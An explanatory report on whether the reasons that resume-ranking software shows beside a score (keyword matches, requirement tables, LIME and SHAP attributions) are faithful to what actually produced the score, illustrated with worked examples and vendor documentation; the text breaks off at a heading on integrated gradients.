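# Are Explanations of Resume-Ranking Scores Faithful to What Drives the Score?

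## How a resume is scored and what makes an explanation faithful

Resume-ranking software sorts job applications for recruiters who have more than they can read. It compares each resume with the job description, gives it a number or a grade, and lists the applicants from highest to lowest. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that roughly 90% of employers now filter or rank candidates with such tools, but qualifies it with "allegedly". Many products also show reasons beside the score: skills that the resume shares with the job description, weights for a handful of factors, or a few sentences of justification. In some products these reasons are the causes of the score, as a recruiter would naturally assume. In others, a separate program writes the reasons, and they can differ from what drove the score. Whether the reasons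 are the actual causes depends on how the software produces the score.

### From upload to the recruiter's screen

After an applicant uploads a resume, a program called a parser extracts the text and sorts it into fields for employers, job titles, dates, degrees and skills. A similar step splits the job description into required and preferred qualifications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, describes the rest of the process as a chain of steps. The system retrieves a limited pool from all available candidates, applies explicit filters such as work authorisation, ranks those who remain, judges the evidence for each person, and passes the result to a recruiter or another program.

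Later ranking steps cannot recover an applicant who is lost early in this chain because a scanned page came out garbled or a job title was too rare for the search to pick up. Zhao and Wei also warn of filters that treat missing information as a "no" or are hidden inside a single score. For an applicant who dropped out in one of these ways, the true explanation is what the parser, search or filter did, because an explanation of the score covers only applicants who received one.

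Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, describe a working system at the job site Indeed, built for recruiters who search for candidates. A large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce words) plans search queries, which return thousands of profiles. A language model then judges each profile against each of the employer's criteria, a scorer produces one number, and a threshold removes low-scoring candidates. A final step compares the remaining candidates as a list, reorders them, and generates the "natural language insights" that accompany the result. Both the insights and the final order are therefore produced after the score. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a similar system, with a retrieval stage, a reranking stage that uses language models, and then a layer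 of business rules. A candidate's position on the screen can therefore depend partly on a business rule that no explanation of the score would mention.

### Three kinds of scorer

A scorer is the model or rule that turns a resume and a job description into a number or grade. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of matches. In Indeed's older scorer, a language model assigned each criterion a level, from explicitly satisfied down to not met. Each level had a fixed value $m_i$ and each criterion a weight $w_i$, with different weights for required and preferred criteria:

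$$S = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Showing the weights and levels fully explains the arithmetic, but not why the language model chose each level. Wang and colleagues see a drawback in adding up the criteria, because each one contributes its points regardless of the others, whereas in real hiring a missing licence can make ten years of experience worthless.

A learned model over embeddings and structured features can capture that sort of dependence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treat each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. Liang and Cao (2026), in *Mira-Embeddings-V1*, compute the cosine of that angle for a job description $q$ and a resume $c$, then subtract a penalty:

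$$s(q,c) = \cos(q,c) - \lambda\, b(q,c)$$

Here $b$, between 0 and 1, comes from a small second network meant to detect candidates with the right title but the wrong seniority or scope, and $\lambda$ is a small constant (0.1 in one set-up). Other scorers of this kind add structured features, such as years in a role or past employers, and learn from data how to combine them. No individual number in an embedding stands for "Python" or "team leadership", so a highlighted skill next to such a score is a reconstruction added afterwards.

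The third kind is a language model prompted with a rubric, a written list of criteria and levels. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used seven criteria: required skills, experience, seniority, domain, preferred skills, education and evidence. Their language models assigned a level to each criterion, and a fixed weighted sum turned the levels into a match score from 0 to 100, so the method is a hybrid.

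One can also skip the sum. Indeed's newer scorer gives a language model the criteria and the profile and reads off the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to each grade $k$ from 1 to 5. The score is the expected grade:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k$$

With 20% on grade 3, 50% on grade 4 and 30% on grade 5, the score is 4.1. In a live experiment, this scorer reduced the rate of poor matches on the employer's side by 27.3% and raised the rate at which employers kept candidates by 7.07%. It is also harder to explain than a sum of verdicts on separate criteria, because those verdicts would now be produced separately from the score and might not agree with it. Wang and colleagues trained the model on labels that combine how well the person meets the employer's requirements with how well the job suits the person, and a bad match on either side alone gives the lowest label. A candidate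 can therefore score low because the model has learned to expect that the job would not appeal to them, which a list of skills would not reveal.

On a product page, "LLM-based" can refer to different kinds of scorer. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes some systems that use GPT-4 or Gemini only to produce embeddings, then compare them by cosine similarity, and others in which the language model itself judges the resume against criteria.

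### An invented example with three candidates

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A firm ranks three applicants with a scorer that has two inputs. The share of required skills that the software finds in the resume is $k$. The similarity of the applicant's past employers to the hiring firm is $e$. Both run from 0 to 1, and the score runs from 0 to 5:

$$S = k + 2e + 2ke$$

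| Candidate | $k$ | $e$ | $2e$ | $2ke$ | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2.04 | 3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 2.74 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 1 |

Candidate A matches the most skills, followed by B and then C, but their scores rank them in the reverse order. A screen that listed matched skills as the reason for the ranking would show the longest list next to the candidate in last place. Even if A matched every required skill, A would score 2.20 and still come last.

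The list is not false, which makes it more misleading. Skills do raise the score, but the size of the increase depends on the employers because of the product term $2ke$. Another tenth of the required skills adds 0.16 points to A's score and 0.28 to C's, so the firm could not truthfully print a single "weight of skills" for all three.

### Score, grade, rank and cut-off

Software can show its result in several forms, and an explanation can be true of one form and false of another. Recruiters often see a rounded grade instead of the raw score, which is the number the calculation produces. For example, Eightfold (2025), a vendor of hiring software, displays a match score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5. On that scale, A, B and C would get 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. If A learned the missing skills, the raw score would rise from 2.04 to 2.20, but the grade would stay at 2.0. The explanation "Learning these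 skills raises your score" would then be true of the raw score but not of the displayed grade.

A candidate's rank depends on the candidate pool, which is everyone the software ranks for the same job. If a fourth applicant joins the pool and scores 3.0, B drops from second place to third, even though B's resume and score haven't changed. If the recruiter reads only the top two resumes, B's now goes unread because of the new applicant.

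Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, measured how much language models' judgments of resumes differ between output formats. They built 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing known qualifications, and asked four models for judgments in six formats, including a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a score out of 100 and a ranking. For a backend software engineer, one model, MiniMax-M3, gave an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the resume lost its evidence of three required qualifications (REST APIs, automated testing and SQL), and rose to 81.2 when the resume gained three preferred ones. The shortlist decision was yes every time, so the missing qualifications explain the 12.5-point drop in score but had no effect on the decision.

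Roy and colleagues also looked for the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions. The cut-offs ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 goes with a yes from one model and a no from another. For two models, even the best cut-off reproduced the decisions with only about 80% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on yeses and on noes). Such a model's scores and decisions are somewhat different judgments, so each would need its own explanation.

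When a model compares resumes, its choice can depend on factors unrelated to the applicants. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of resumes side by side, and two of the models picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. The order of presentation was part of the reason for those picks, whatever explanation accompanied them.

An applicant's rank also depends partly on chance. Ul Haq and colleagues scored the same 572 resumes seven times, in 11 pools of 41 to 65, and compared each run's top five with the five best by average score. In a typical run, 29.6% of the places on that reference shortlist went to different applicants with GPT-6 Luna, and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, even though only 1.7% of Sol's fit-or-not labels flipped. Ties near fifth place account for some of this, since the models' scores are coarse. An explanation that cites only the resume cannot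 account for an applicant placing sixth in one run and fourth in the next, because the resume is the same both times.

The stakes are highest at the cut-off for human review. Liang and Cao treat a recruiter's attention as a fixed budget and regard overlooking a qualified person as the main risk. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a lawsuit by job seekers, alleges that employers often discard lower-ranked candidates before a human looks at the application. Kulp (2026) reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* that Eightfold disputes the claims, and the company says on its own page that recruiters can view candidates in any order and hire anyone they choose. Where a hard cut-off does operate, recruiters see the on-screen reasons only for candidates above it, because nobody opens the profiles below.

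### What counts as a faithful explanation

The decision basis of a score or rank is the inputs it actually depends on and how they are combined. The basis for C's score is $k$, $e$ and the formula. The basis for C's first place also includes the values of A and B.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a score produced separately from the scoring calculation, either afterwards or alongside it. LinkedIn's system for rating how well a member fits a job is a clear example. According to *LANTERN* (2025), it generates a match rating and a written explanation as separate outputs, and LinkedIn queries the rating 30 times as often because members see the explanation only if they ask for it. Most ratings therefore have no explanation. The LinkedIn researchers list consistency between the rating and the explanation among the problems they had to work on.

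Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the basis of the model's decision. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction is standard in natural language processing research, and its most cited statement is in Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They warn that readers cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. They also describe a common design in which a text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce reasons that sound good, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's calculation.

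A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, even though it is reconstructed after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of models labelled "inherently interpretable", which they call a claim that somebody still has to verify. A published table of weights can show exactly how a score was added up but explain the ranking poorly if a later step reorders the candidates.

Faithfulness comes in degrees because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. "C comes first because C's past employers most resemble ours" omits the product term but is still a fair account of the order. "C matches half of the required skills" is true of the resume but doesn't explain why C ranks first. Measuring this difference is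 harder. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still concludes that no single metric is enough across tasks. Researchers usually change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

### A faithful explanation of a bad score, and the reverse

Whether a score is good is a separate question from whether its explanation is faithful. Castleman and colleagues give two requirements for a good score, neither of which covers explanations. Relevant qualifications should affect the outcome (criterion validity), and irrelevant characteristics should not (discriminant validity).

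A faithful explanation can reveal that a score is unsound. In one test by Roy and colleagues, the model GPT-OSS-120B scored copies of a mid-level IT resume that differed only in the applicant's name. Pooja Nadar, whose surname is associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes that India's constitution protects, and Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not, both got 85. After the researchers removed two qualifications from both copies, Nadar got 55 and Duraisamy 78. A faithful explanation of the 23-point gap could cite only the surname or random variation, since nothing else differed, and neither is a valid reason to score the applicants differently. Such an explanation would not establish a pattern of caste bias, because Roy and colleagues selected such cases afterwards, found gaps in the opposite direction too, and found no statistically significant association overall.

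The problem also arises, in a milder form, with the invented scorer. A faithful explanation of C's first place documents that the firm's software gives more weight to familiar employers than to matched skills. Someone may then ask whether $e$ is a proxy, an input that carries information about another attribute, such as race or social class.

In the reverse case, a good score comes with an unfaithful explanation, which can happen without any malfunction. Castleman and colleagues found, without relying on the model's explanations, that Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, picked the better-qualified of two resumes in 96% of pairs. If another program added a paragraph about the candidate's leadership potential to each pick, the picks would be just as good, but the paragraphs would have no connection to them. Even a correct argument for the right candidate can be unfaithful, because the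 model may have reached the same conclusion in a different way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point about explanations in general.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example, a fictional system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights tend to accompany correct outputs, but the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decides. By the same logic, if an employer's recruiters choose better people once explanations are switched on, the employer has learned that the explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

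## Keyword matches and requirement tables shown with a score

A match display compares a job's requirements with the contents of a resume. The simplest kind, a keyword-match explanation, lists or highlights the terms that the job posting and the resume share. A requirement table marks each qualification as met or not met. Both are convincing because a recruiter can check them against the resume in a few seconds, but they explain the score only if the scorer used the comparison they show.

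### How software builds a match display

The software first extracts skills from the resume and the job description. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) give an example from Eightfold, where they work, in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. The parser removed the personal details from a data scientist's resume and returned 24 skills, including "Python", "Strategy", "Machine Learning" and "ML". The last two are the same skill, so a raw count would include it twice.

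Extractors also miss skills. In *JobMatchAI*, Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) built a system that ranks jobs for a person who uploads a resume. On 45 labelled resumes, 94% of the skills it extracted were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills in the resumes. They had made the extractor strict because they feared that false skills would distort the search. When they loosened it, it found about half of the skills, about 65% of those it extracted were correct, and the ranking got slightly better. With the strict setting, a "missing skill" label would be weak evidence that an applicant lacks the skill, because the extractor misses most of the skills in a resume.

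A skill can also be shown as missing because the software didn't read the text that mentions it. According to Bullhorn's *Relevancy Column*, a help page for its recruiting software, the skill comparison reads the resume text in the candidate's record and ignores the attached file.

Next, the software maps different names for the same skill to one entry in a taxonomy, a standard catalogue of skills. Vyas and colleagues use ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, and add their own table of synonyms, which changes "k8s" to "Kubernetes", for example. Their system also links related skills, such as Kubernetes and Docker. A tool too new to be in ESCO counts only if somebody has added it by hand.

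The software can then compare the two lists exactly. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of shared skills divided by the number of different skills on either list. With $R$ for the resume's skills and $Q$ for the job's:

$$J = \frac{|R \cap Q|}{|R \cup Q|}$$

This formula can give a lower score to an applicant who has more of the required skills. An applicant who has all five required skills and lists 15 others gets 5/20, or 0.25, while one who lists three of the five and nothing else gets 3/5, or 0.60. JobMatchAI uses this index for its skill factor, with a bonus for related skills, so a longer list of matches can go with a lower skill score.

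A scorer can instead compare embeddings. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* describes software that gives each skill phrase a vector, with "Pandas" (a Python library) closer to "Python" than to "Panda". The scorer then compares one vector for all of the candidate's skills with one for all of the job's, so a display of individual skills needs a separate calculation.

Skills can be similar to different degrees, so a display that sorts them into matches and gaps needs a threshold. Oracle's documentation gives an example of matching an existing employee to a job profile. The job requires Artificial Intelligence and Data Science. The employee has Artificial Intelligence, which counts as 1, but instead of Data Science has only Analytical Thinking, which counts as 0.3 because its embedding is somewhat similar. The match score is the average, 0.65. The screen lists anything below 0.5 as a skill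 to acquire, so the employee sees Data Science as a gap, even though the partial match added 0.15 to the score.

Finally, the software highlights the results. Bullhorn marks matching skills in green, similar ones in blue and missing ones in grey. The summary that appears when a recruiter hovers over the score shows at most five skills, and a separate panel has the full list.

### Displays computed beside the score

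Many products run this whole sequence separately from the scorer, much as LinkedIn generates its written explanations separately from its ratings. Bullhorn computes its score by comparing vectors and also draws on data about past placements. The company tells recruiters they can open a panel to see how the software determined the match, but the panel it describes covers the job title and skills, not past placements.

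Eightfold has published enough to compare its explanations more closely with the features its model uses. The company says its platform can explain how the model derived a score, with breakdowns that include "skill relevance, work relevance, and job title relevance". Its engineer describes hundreds of features. The table pairs each of the main ones with the heading it seems most likely to fall under. These pairings are inferences, not something Eightfold has published.

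| Input to the score | Likeliest heading in the breakdown |
|---|---|
| Similarity of all skills, and of recently used skills | Skill relevance |
| Similarity of the current job title, adjusted by a predicted next title | Job title relevance |
| Similarity of past employers to those associated with the role | Work relevance |
| Similarity of the predicted next employer to the hiring firm | Work relevance, if any |
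| Closeness to chosen "ideal candidates" and to the hiring manager | None obvious |

A neural network predicts a person's next employer from their sequence of past employers and outputs the prediction as a vector. Eightfold calls the result "hireability". It forecasts what the applicant will do, based on other people's careers, but a recruiter who reads "work relevance" would probably take it for a judgment of the applicant's experience.

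The ideal candidates are a handful of successful hires or current employees, whom recruiters can choose. The scorer measures how close each applicant is to them in skills, titles, employers and experience. Two firms with identical job descriptions could therefore give the same resume different scores if they chose different ideal candidates. A final model combines all the features. It was trained on tens of millions of past applications, using records of which candidates advanced, got hired or did well.

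The documents show that the breakdown could leave out something important, but they don't prove that it misleads anyone. Eightfold presents its three headings as examples, and "work relevance" may well summarise the employer features. To find a serious omission, a tester would have to change the employers or the ideal candidates and see whether the score changed while the breakdown stayed the same.

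No outside test of that kind appears to be public. The published tests measured Eightfold's scores, and their results would be the same if every breakdown were replaced with random text. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covered the scores, and BABL AI completed another bias audit in March 2026. Anzenberg and colleagues tested their employer's product on about 10,000 real applications and found that it ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general language model. The racial group with the lowest rate of high scores received them at 95.7% of the rate of the highest group.

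Oracle's display for outside applicants raises a similar doubt. Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* presents four criteria (profile, skills, experience and education) as the reasons for a suggestion, each with up to three stars. The models behind the suggestion also use licences, certificates and past achievements, which none of the four descriptions mentions. The education stars reflect only the most recent education, but the models' inputs include "Degrees", in the plural. An applicant with a relevant master's degree and a later, unrelated diploma might get few stars for education even if the master's degree contributed to the suggestion.

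Dayforce, another vendor, combines keyword matching with the employer's hiring history. Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025) explains that the software uses keywords to compare the application with the job description, and also compares the applicant's experience with that of earlier candidates. It also learns from which candidates the employer advanced and which it declined before an interview, typically once a job has 20 examples of each. The weight of each element then depends on how likely it is to lead to an interview. If an employer has no historical data, grades initially depend only on the match with the job description.

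The same list of keywords can therefore explain most of a candidate's grade when the employer is a new customer, but much less of it a year later, when recruiters' past choices have changed the weights. The candidate's report card may also omit some elements until enough data exists. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) describes how a recruiter who disagrees with a grade can assign a different one. After that, the card's details still refer to the original grade.

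Al Awad and Omar are unusually candid about the gap. Al Awad and Omar (2026), in *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI*, built a recommender for job seekers that shows the words shared by a search and a job posting. They write that this "does not fully interpret the internal embedding space". Their formulas allow a rough estimate of how much it leaves out. The basic score gives word matching a weight of 0.6 and embedding similarity 0.4:

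$$s_{\text{hybrid}} = 0.4\, s_{\text{sem}} + 0.6\, s_{\text{lex}}$$

An optional neural network can then rescore the top results. Its score has a weight of 0.7 and the basic score has a weight of 0.3, so word matching drops to 0.3 × 0.6, or 18% of the total weight. The neural network takes the same words as input, so they may also affect the other 82%, but the list of shared words doesn't show how. Al Awad and Omar's system also shows the user whether word matching, embeddings or the neural network did most to support each result. Few of the commercial displays above offer anything comparable.

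### Where a match display departs from the score

The invented scorer from the first section, $S = k + 2e + 2ke$, illustrates the possible failures. If the job has ten required skills, A matches nine, B seven and C five.

**Omitted inputs.** The screen lists matched skills but not $e$, the similarity of past employers. If $e$ were zero, C's score would fall by 2.70 points, from 3.20 to 0.50.

**Wrong weights.** Suppose the vendor adds employers to the display and labels the factors "skills 70%, employers 30%". Those weights would give A 0.72, B 0.67 and C 0.62, the reverse of the real order. The explanation is still unfaithful, even though it now shows both inputs. An honest vendor could make this mistake by copying weights from an older version of the scorer, or by publishing an average for a model whose weights change from job to job, as Dayforce's do.

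**A highlighted term may have had little or no effect on the score.** In the word-matching formula that Al Awad and Omar use, a term counts for more when fewer postings contain it. In their dataset of 31,262 postings, a term found in 100 would have almost eight times the weight of a term found in 15,000, and a term found in every posting would have practically none, yet a highlighter can colour all three alike. Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023) describes a skills score whose details appear alongside the applicant's job experience. The score ignores total years of work, how long the applicant used a skill, and how recently they acquired it, but a recruiter who sees 15 years of experience next to the rating "Strong" could easily assume that one contributed to the other.

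**Missing terms that the scorer inferred.** Suppose C's resume mentions Docker but not Kubernetes, which the job requires. The scorer counts similar skills towards $k$, so it includes Kubernetes among C's five. Without that credit, C's score would be 2.92. The display uses a stricter threshold and marks Kubernetes as missing. C may then spend a month learning Kubernetes without raising the score, because the scorer had already counted it.

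Recruiters can notice that an input has been left out if the order of candidates looks strange. The other failures are harder to see because each entry on the screen is true of the resume, or at least looks true.

### Displays that are the calculation

A vendor can avoid most of these failures by showing the calculation. In Workday's *Create Candidate Rating Template* (2024), for instance, the employer chooses the fields, the points for each value and the weights. In Workday's example, the city has a weight of 60 and the degree 40. An applicant in Atlanta with a bachelor's degree gets the full 60 for the city and 80% of the 40 for the degree, for a total of 92.

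Anyone can recompute this score and work out another applicant's. An applicant in Dublin with a PhD would get 48 + 40 = 88 and rank below the Atlanta applicant with the bachelor's degree. An employer might not want that result, but the explanation is faithful, and the employer can easily see which number to change.

JobMatchAI's score is a weighted sum, like that of Indeed's older scorer, but it uses a richer set of six factors, each with a result from 0 to 1. The table uses the system's default weights with invented results for one candidate and job.

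| Factor | Weight | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.210 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| Location | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Salary | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| Similarity of the texts' embeddings | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.070 |
| Company fit | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.020 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **0.705** |

Skills have the largest weight, but experience contributes the most to this score. The user can see that a perfect location match would add 0.075, and can adjust the weights with sliders to see how the ranking changes. Nobody can interpret the embedding similarity, but it contributes at most 0.10 to the score. The skill factor is less transparent than it looks because it relies on an extractor that misses most skills and on someone's decisions about which skills are related.

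The sum also explains only the jobs that the search stage passes to it. JobMatchAI's search stage put 35% of the relevant jobs in its top 100, compared with 57% for ordinary keyword search. Vyas and colleagues call fixing this their main engineering priority.

JobMatchAI then passes the six results and their skill links to a language model that writes a short explanation. The language model receives neither the resume nor the job posting and has no influence on the score. As Vyas and colleagues argue, it can therefore explain a ranking but never inflate one, but its explanation can still omit the main cause of the score. The team audited 95 explanations for 16 user profiles and found no unsupported claims. The explanations mentioned a weakness in 86 of the 91 cases with a weak factor, but only 67 of the 95 (70.5%) named the factor that contributed most. That share was 93.8% for strong matches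 and under 60% for the rest, where the explanations tended to focus on weaknesses.

The audit looked for keywords, so it may have missed indirect mentions. Even so, this is an easy case, because the language model was given the complete and correct reasons. In a separate test, 20 students and job seekers, none of them recruiters, rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness, which is a measure of plausibility.

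#### Workday's change of August 2026

Workday, a large vendor, has now also moved in this direction with its HiredScore product, which grades applicants from A to D. Workday's *HiredScore Grades* (2023) defines A as meeting or exceeding the basic requirements, B as meeting them, C as meeting only some, and D as not meeting them. Until recently, the software translated each qualification into a preset framework before grading. In August, Workday (2026) introduced an alternative, "Fit & Gap", for customers who opt in. With Fit & Gap, a language model judges each requirement separately against the parsed resume, and those judgments set the grade. Applicants who meet all the basic requirements get an A or B, and the others get a C or D. The preferred qualifications and the scores on the basic ones then separate A from B and C from D.

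The recruiter sees which requirements the applicant met, how they influenced the grade, an explanation of each verdict, and pointers to the relevant parts of the resume. This makes it easy to catch several errors that a highlighted keyword next to a learned score would not reveal. If an applicant has met every basic requirement and still has a C, something is wrong with the grading. If the table marks a degree as missing and the resume lists one, the recruiter knows which verdict to correct.

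Much of the process remains opaque. The table shows that a "not met" verdict lowered the grade, but not what in the language model produced that verdict, and the sentence attached to it may not be the reason for it. This matters less when a recruiter can check the verdict themselves. In its July product manual, Workday (2026) recommends objective requirements such as "2 years of experience in machine learning" over subjective ones such as "Relevant knowledge of Python". A recruiter can check the first against dates on a resume, but can only agree or disagree with the language model about the second.

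In an earlier release note, Workday (2026) describes how its parser labels each qualification in the job description as required or preferred, and as screenable or not, depending on whether a typical resume contains enough information to judge it. These labels determine what the software grades. If the parser mistakes a preferred qualification for a required one, an applicant who should get a B can get a C, even though each row of the table looks correct. The step from B to A is also hard to reconstruct because it depends partly on scores for the basic requirements. Two applicants with the same pattern of "met" and "not met" could therefore get different letters.

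The applicant's profile in HiredScore also has an "insights" section that highlights parts of the resume. One of Workday's examples is "Worked at a F500 Company" (a Fortune 500 company, one of the largest in the US). Workday describes these insights as information for screening and doesn't connect them to the grade. The same profile can therefore show a recruiter a requirement table that determines the grade and a highlight that may have nothing to do with it, with little to tell them apart.

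The public testing here also concerns bias. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside analysis of applicants for jobs at Workday itself between September 2025 and February 2026. The analysis found no evidence of disparate impact in the grades, but it predates the new method and didn't examine explanations.

### The argument for interpretable scorers

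*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for showing the calculation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere. If it always agreed with the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which. She concludes that for decisions with serious consequences, organisations should use models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or sums of a few terms.

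Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. She also points out that a complicated secret formula makes it hard to notice a typing error in somebody's record. The equivalent in hiring is a parsing error, which a reader can spot in a requirement table but not from a score alone.

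Resumes fit her argument less neatly than criminal records do, because they are text. A system has to turn the text into features before a simple formula can add them up, and both JobMatchAI and HiredScore use a neural network for part of this step. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear model with heavily processed inputs isn't necessarily easier to understand than a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification also applies here. JobMatchAI's sum is interpretable from the six factors onwards, and HiredScore's grade from the verdicts onwards.

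The evidence on accuracy in hiring is mixed. Indeed got fewer poor matches when it replaced its weighted sum with a language model's overall grade. That suggests the sum was less accurate, but the new scorer also took into account whether the job would suit the candidate, which may explain some of the gain. By contrast, Al Awad and Omar's neural reranker raised the share of relevant jobs in the top ten only from 79.0% to 79.5%, a difference far smaller than the variation between searches. But they had no human judgments and counted jobs with the same title as the most relevant, which favours word matching. Neither experiment compares a carefully built interpretable scorer with an opaque one on the same hiring decisions, which is the comparison needed to test Rudin's argument.

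Some of the supposed drawback of interpretable scoring comes from assuming that it must be additive. A simple rule can make a missing licence decisive. Workday's grading gives a C or D to anyone who fails a basic requirement, however strong the rest of the resume is, and a recruiter can still follow it. The invented scorer includes a product term, and anyone can still compute its score by hand.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had more to take in. Even a faithful requirement table might have the same effect on a busy recruiter, who could follow the arithmetic but fail to question the score.

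Employers also worry that applicants will game a formula they can see. With the invented scorer, B could copy the three missing skills from the job description into the resume, which would raise $k$ from 0.7 to 1.0 and B's score from 2.74 to 3.40, ahead of C. Rudin responds to this sort of objection that a score open to gaming measures the wrong thing, and that a better one would rise only when the person improved. That standard is reasonable for a credit score, which depends on records that banks keep, but it is much harder to meet with resumes because applicants write the evidence themselves.

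## Feature attributions for one candidate's score

An employer that keeps an opaque scorer can still use a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each input contributed to a score or ranking. Beside candidate C's score of 3.20, for example, a screen might show "skills +0.95, past employers +2.25". LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are three of the best-known ways to compute these numbers. All three produce post-hoc explanations, but they probe the scorer itself, so they are more likely to be faithful than a match display that ignores the scorer.

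### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It relies on the idea that a complicated scorer may behave almost like a weighted sum as long as one looks only at resumes similar to the candidate's. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the procedure for patient records, and it works the same way for resumes:

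1. Create altered copies of the resume by removing words or changing fields, usually at random.
2. Run the scorer on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum with few terms to the scores, so that it is most accurate for the closest copies.
5. Report the coefficients of that sum as the importance of the features.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

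$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the scorer, $x$ is the original resume, $z$ is an altered copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the number of features $g$ uses.

For C, if the copies stay very close to the original, LIME gives skills a coefficient of 2.8 and employers 3.0. These slopes show how fast C's score rises with each input. If the copies instead vary skills and employers independently around the average of the candidate pool, and are weighted equally, the coefficients become 2.2 and 3.4. Only the size of the neighbourhood has changed, since C and the scorer are the same. The coefficients also don't add up to C's score, or to its difference from some reference score, which makes it hard to check whether the explanation has left something out.

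### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains that they treat each feature as a player in a game and calculate how much it contributes to the outcome. The formula, the Shapley value, comes from 1950s game theory.

To compute it by hand, start from a baseline, which is a reference profile such as an empty one. Replace the baseline's features with the candidate's, one at a time, and record how much the score changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so go through every possible order and take the average. With two features, this takes only four scores per baseline:

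| Features taken from C | Score, rest from an empty profile (0, 0) | Score, rest from the pool average (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 2.74 |
| Skills only | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| Employers only | 1.80 | 3.76 |
| Both | 3.20 | 3.20 |

Starting from the empty profile, C's skills raise the score by 0.50 if they are added first and by 1.40 if they are added after the employers, so their Shapley value is the average, +0.95. The employers raise it by 1.80 if they are added first and by 2.70 if they are added after the skills, which averages +2.25. The two Shapley values sum to 3.20, the full difference between C's score and the empty profile's.

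The general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|N|-|T|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $T$ a set that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(T)$ the score when only the features in $T$ come from the candidate. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$.

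With 30 features there are more than a billion sets to score, so software usually avoids scoring them all. Kernel SHAP scores a sample of the sets and fits a weighted regression, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. Tree SHAP computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees.

### Integrated gradients

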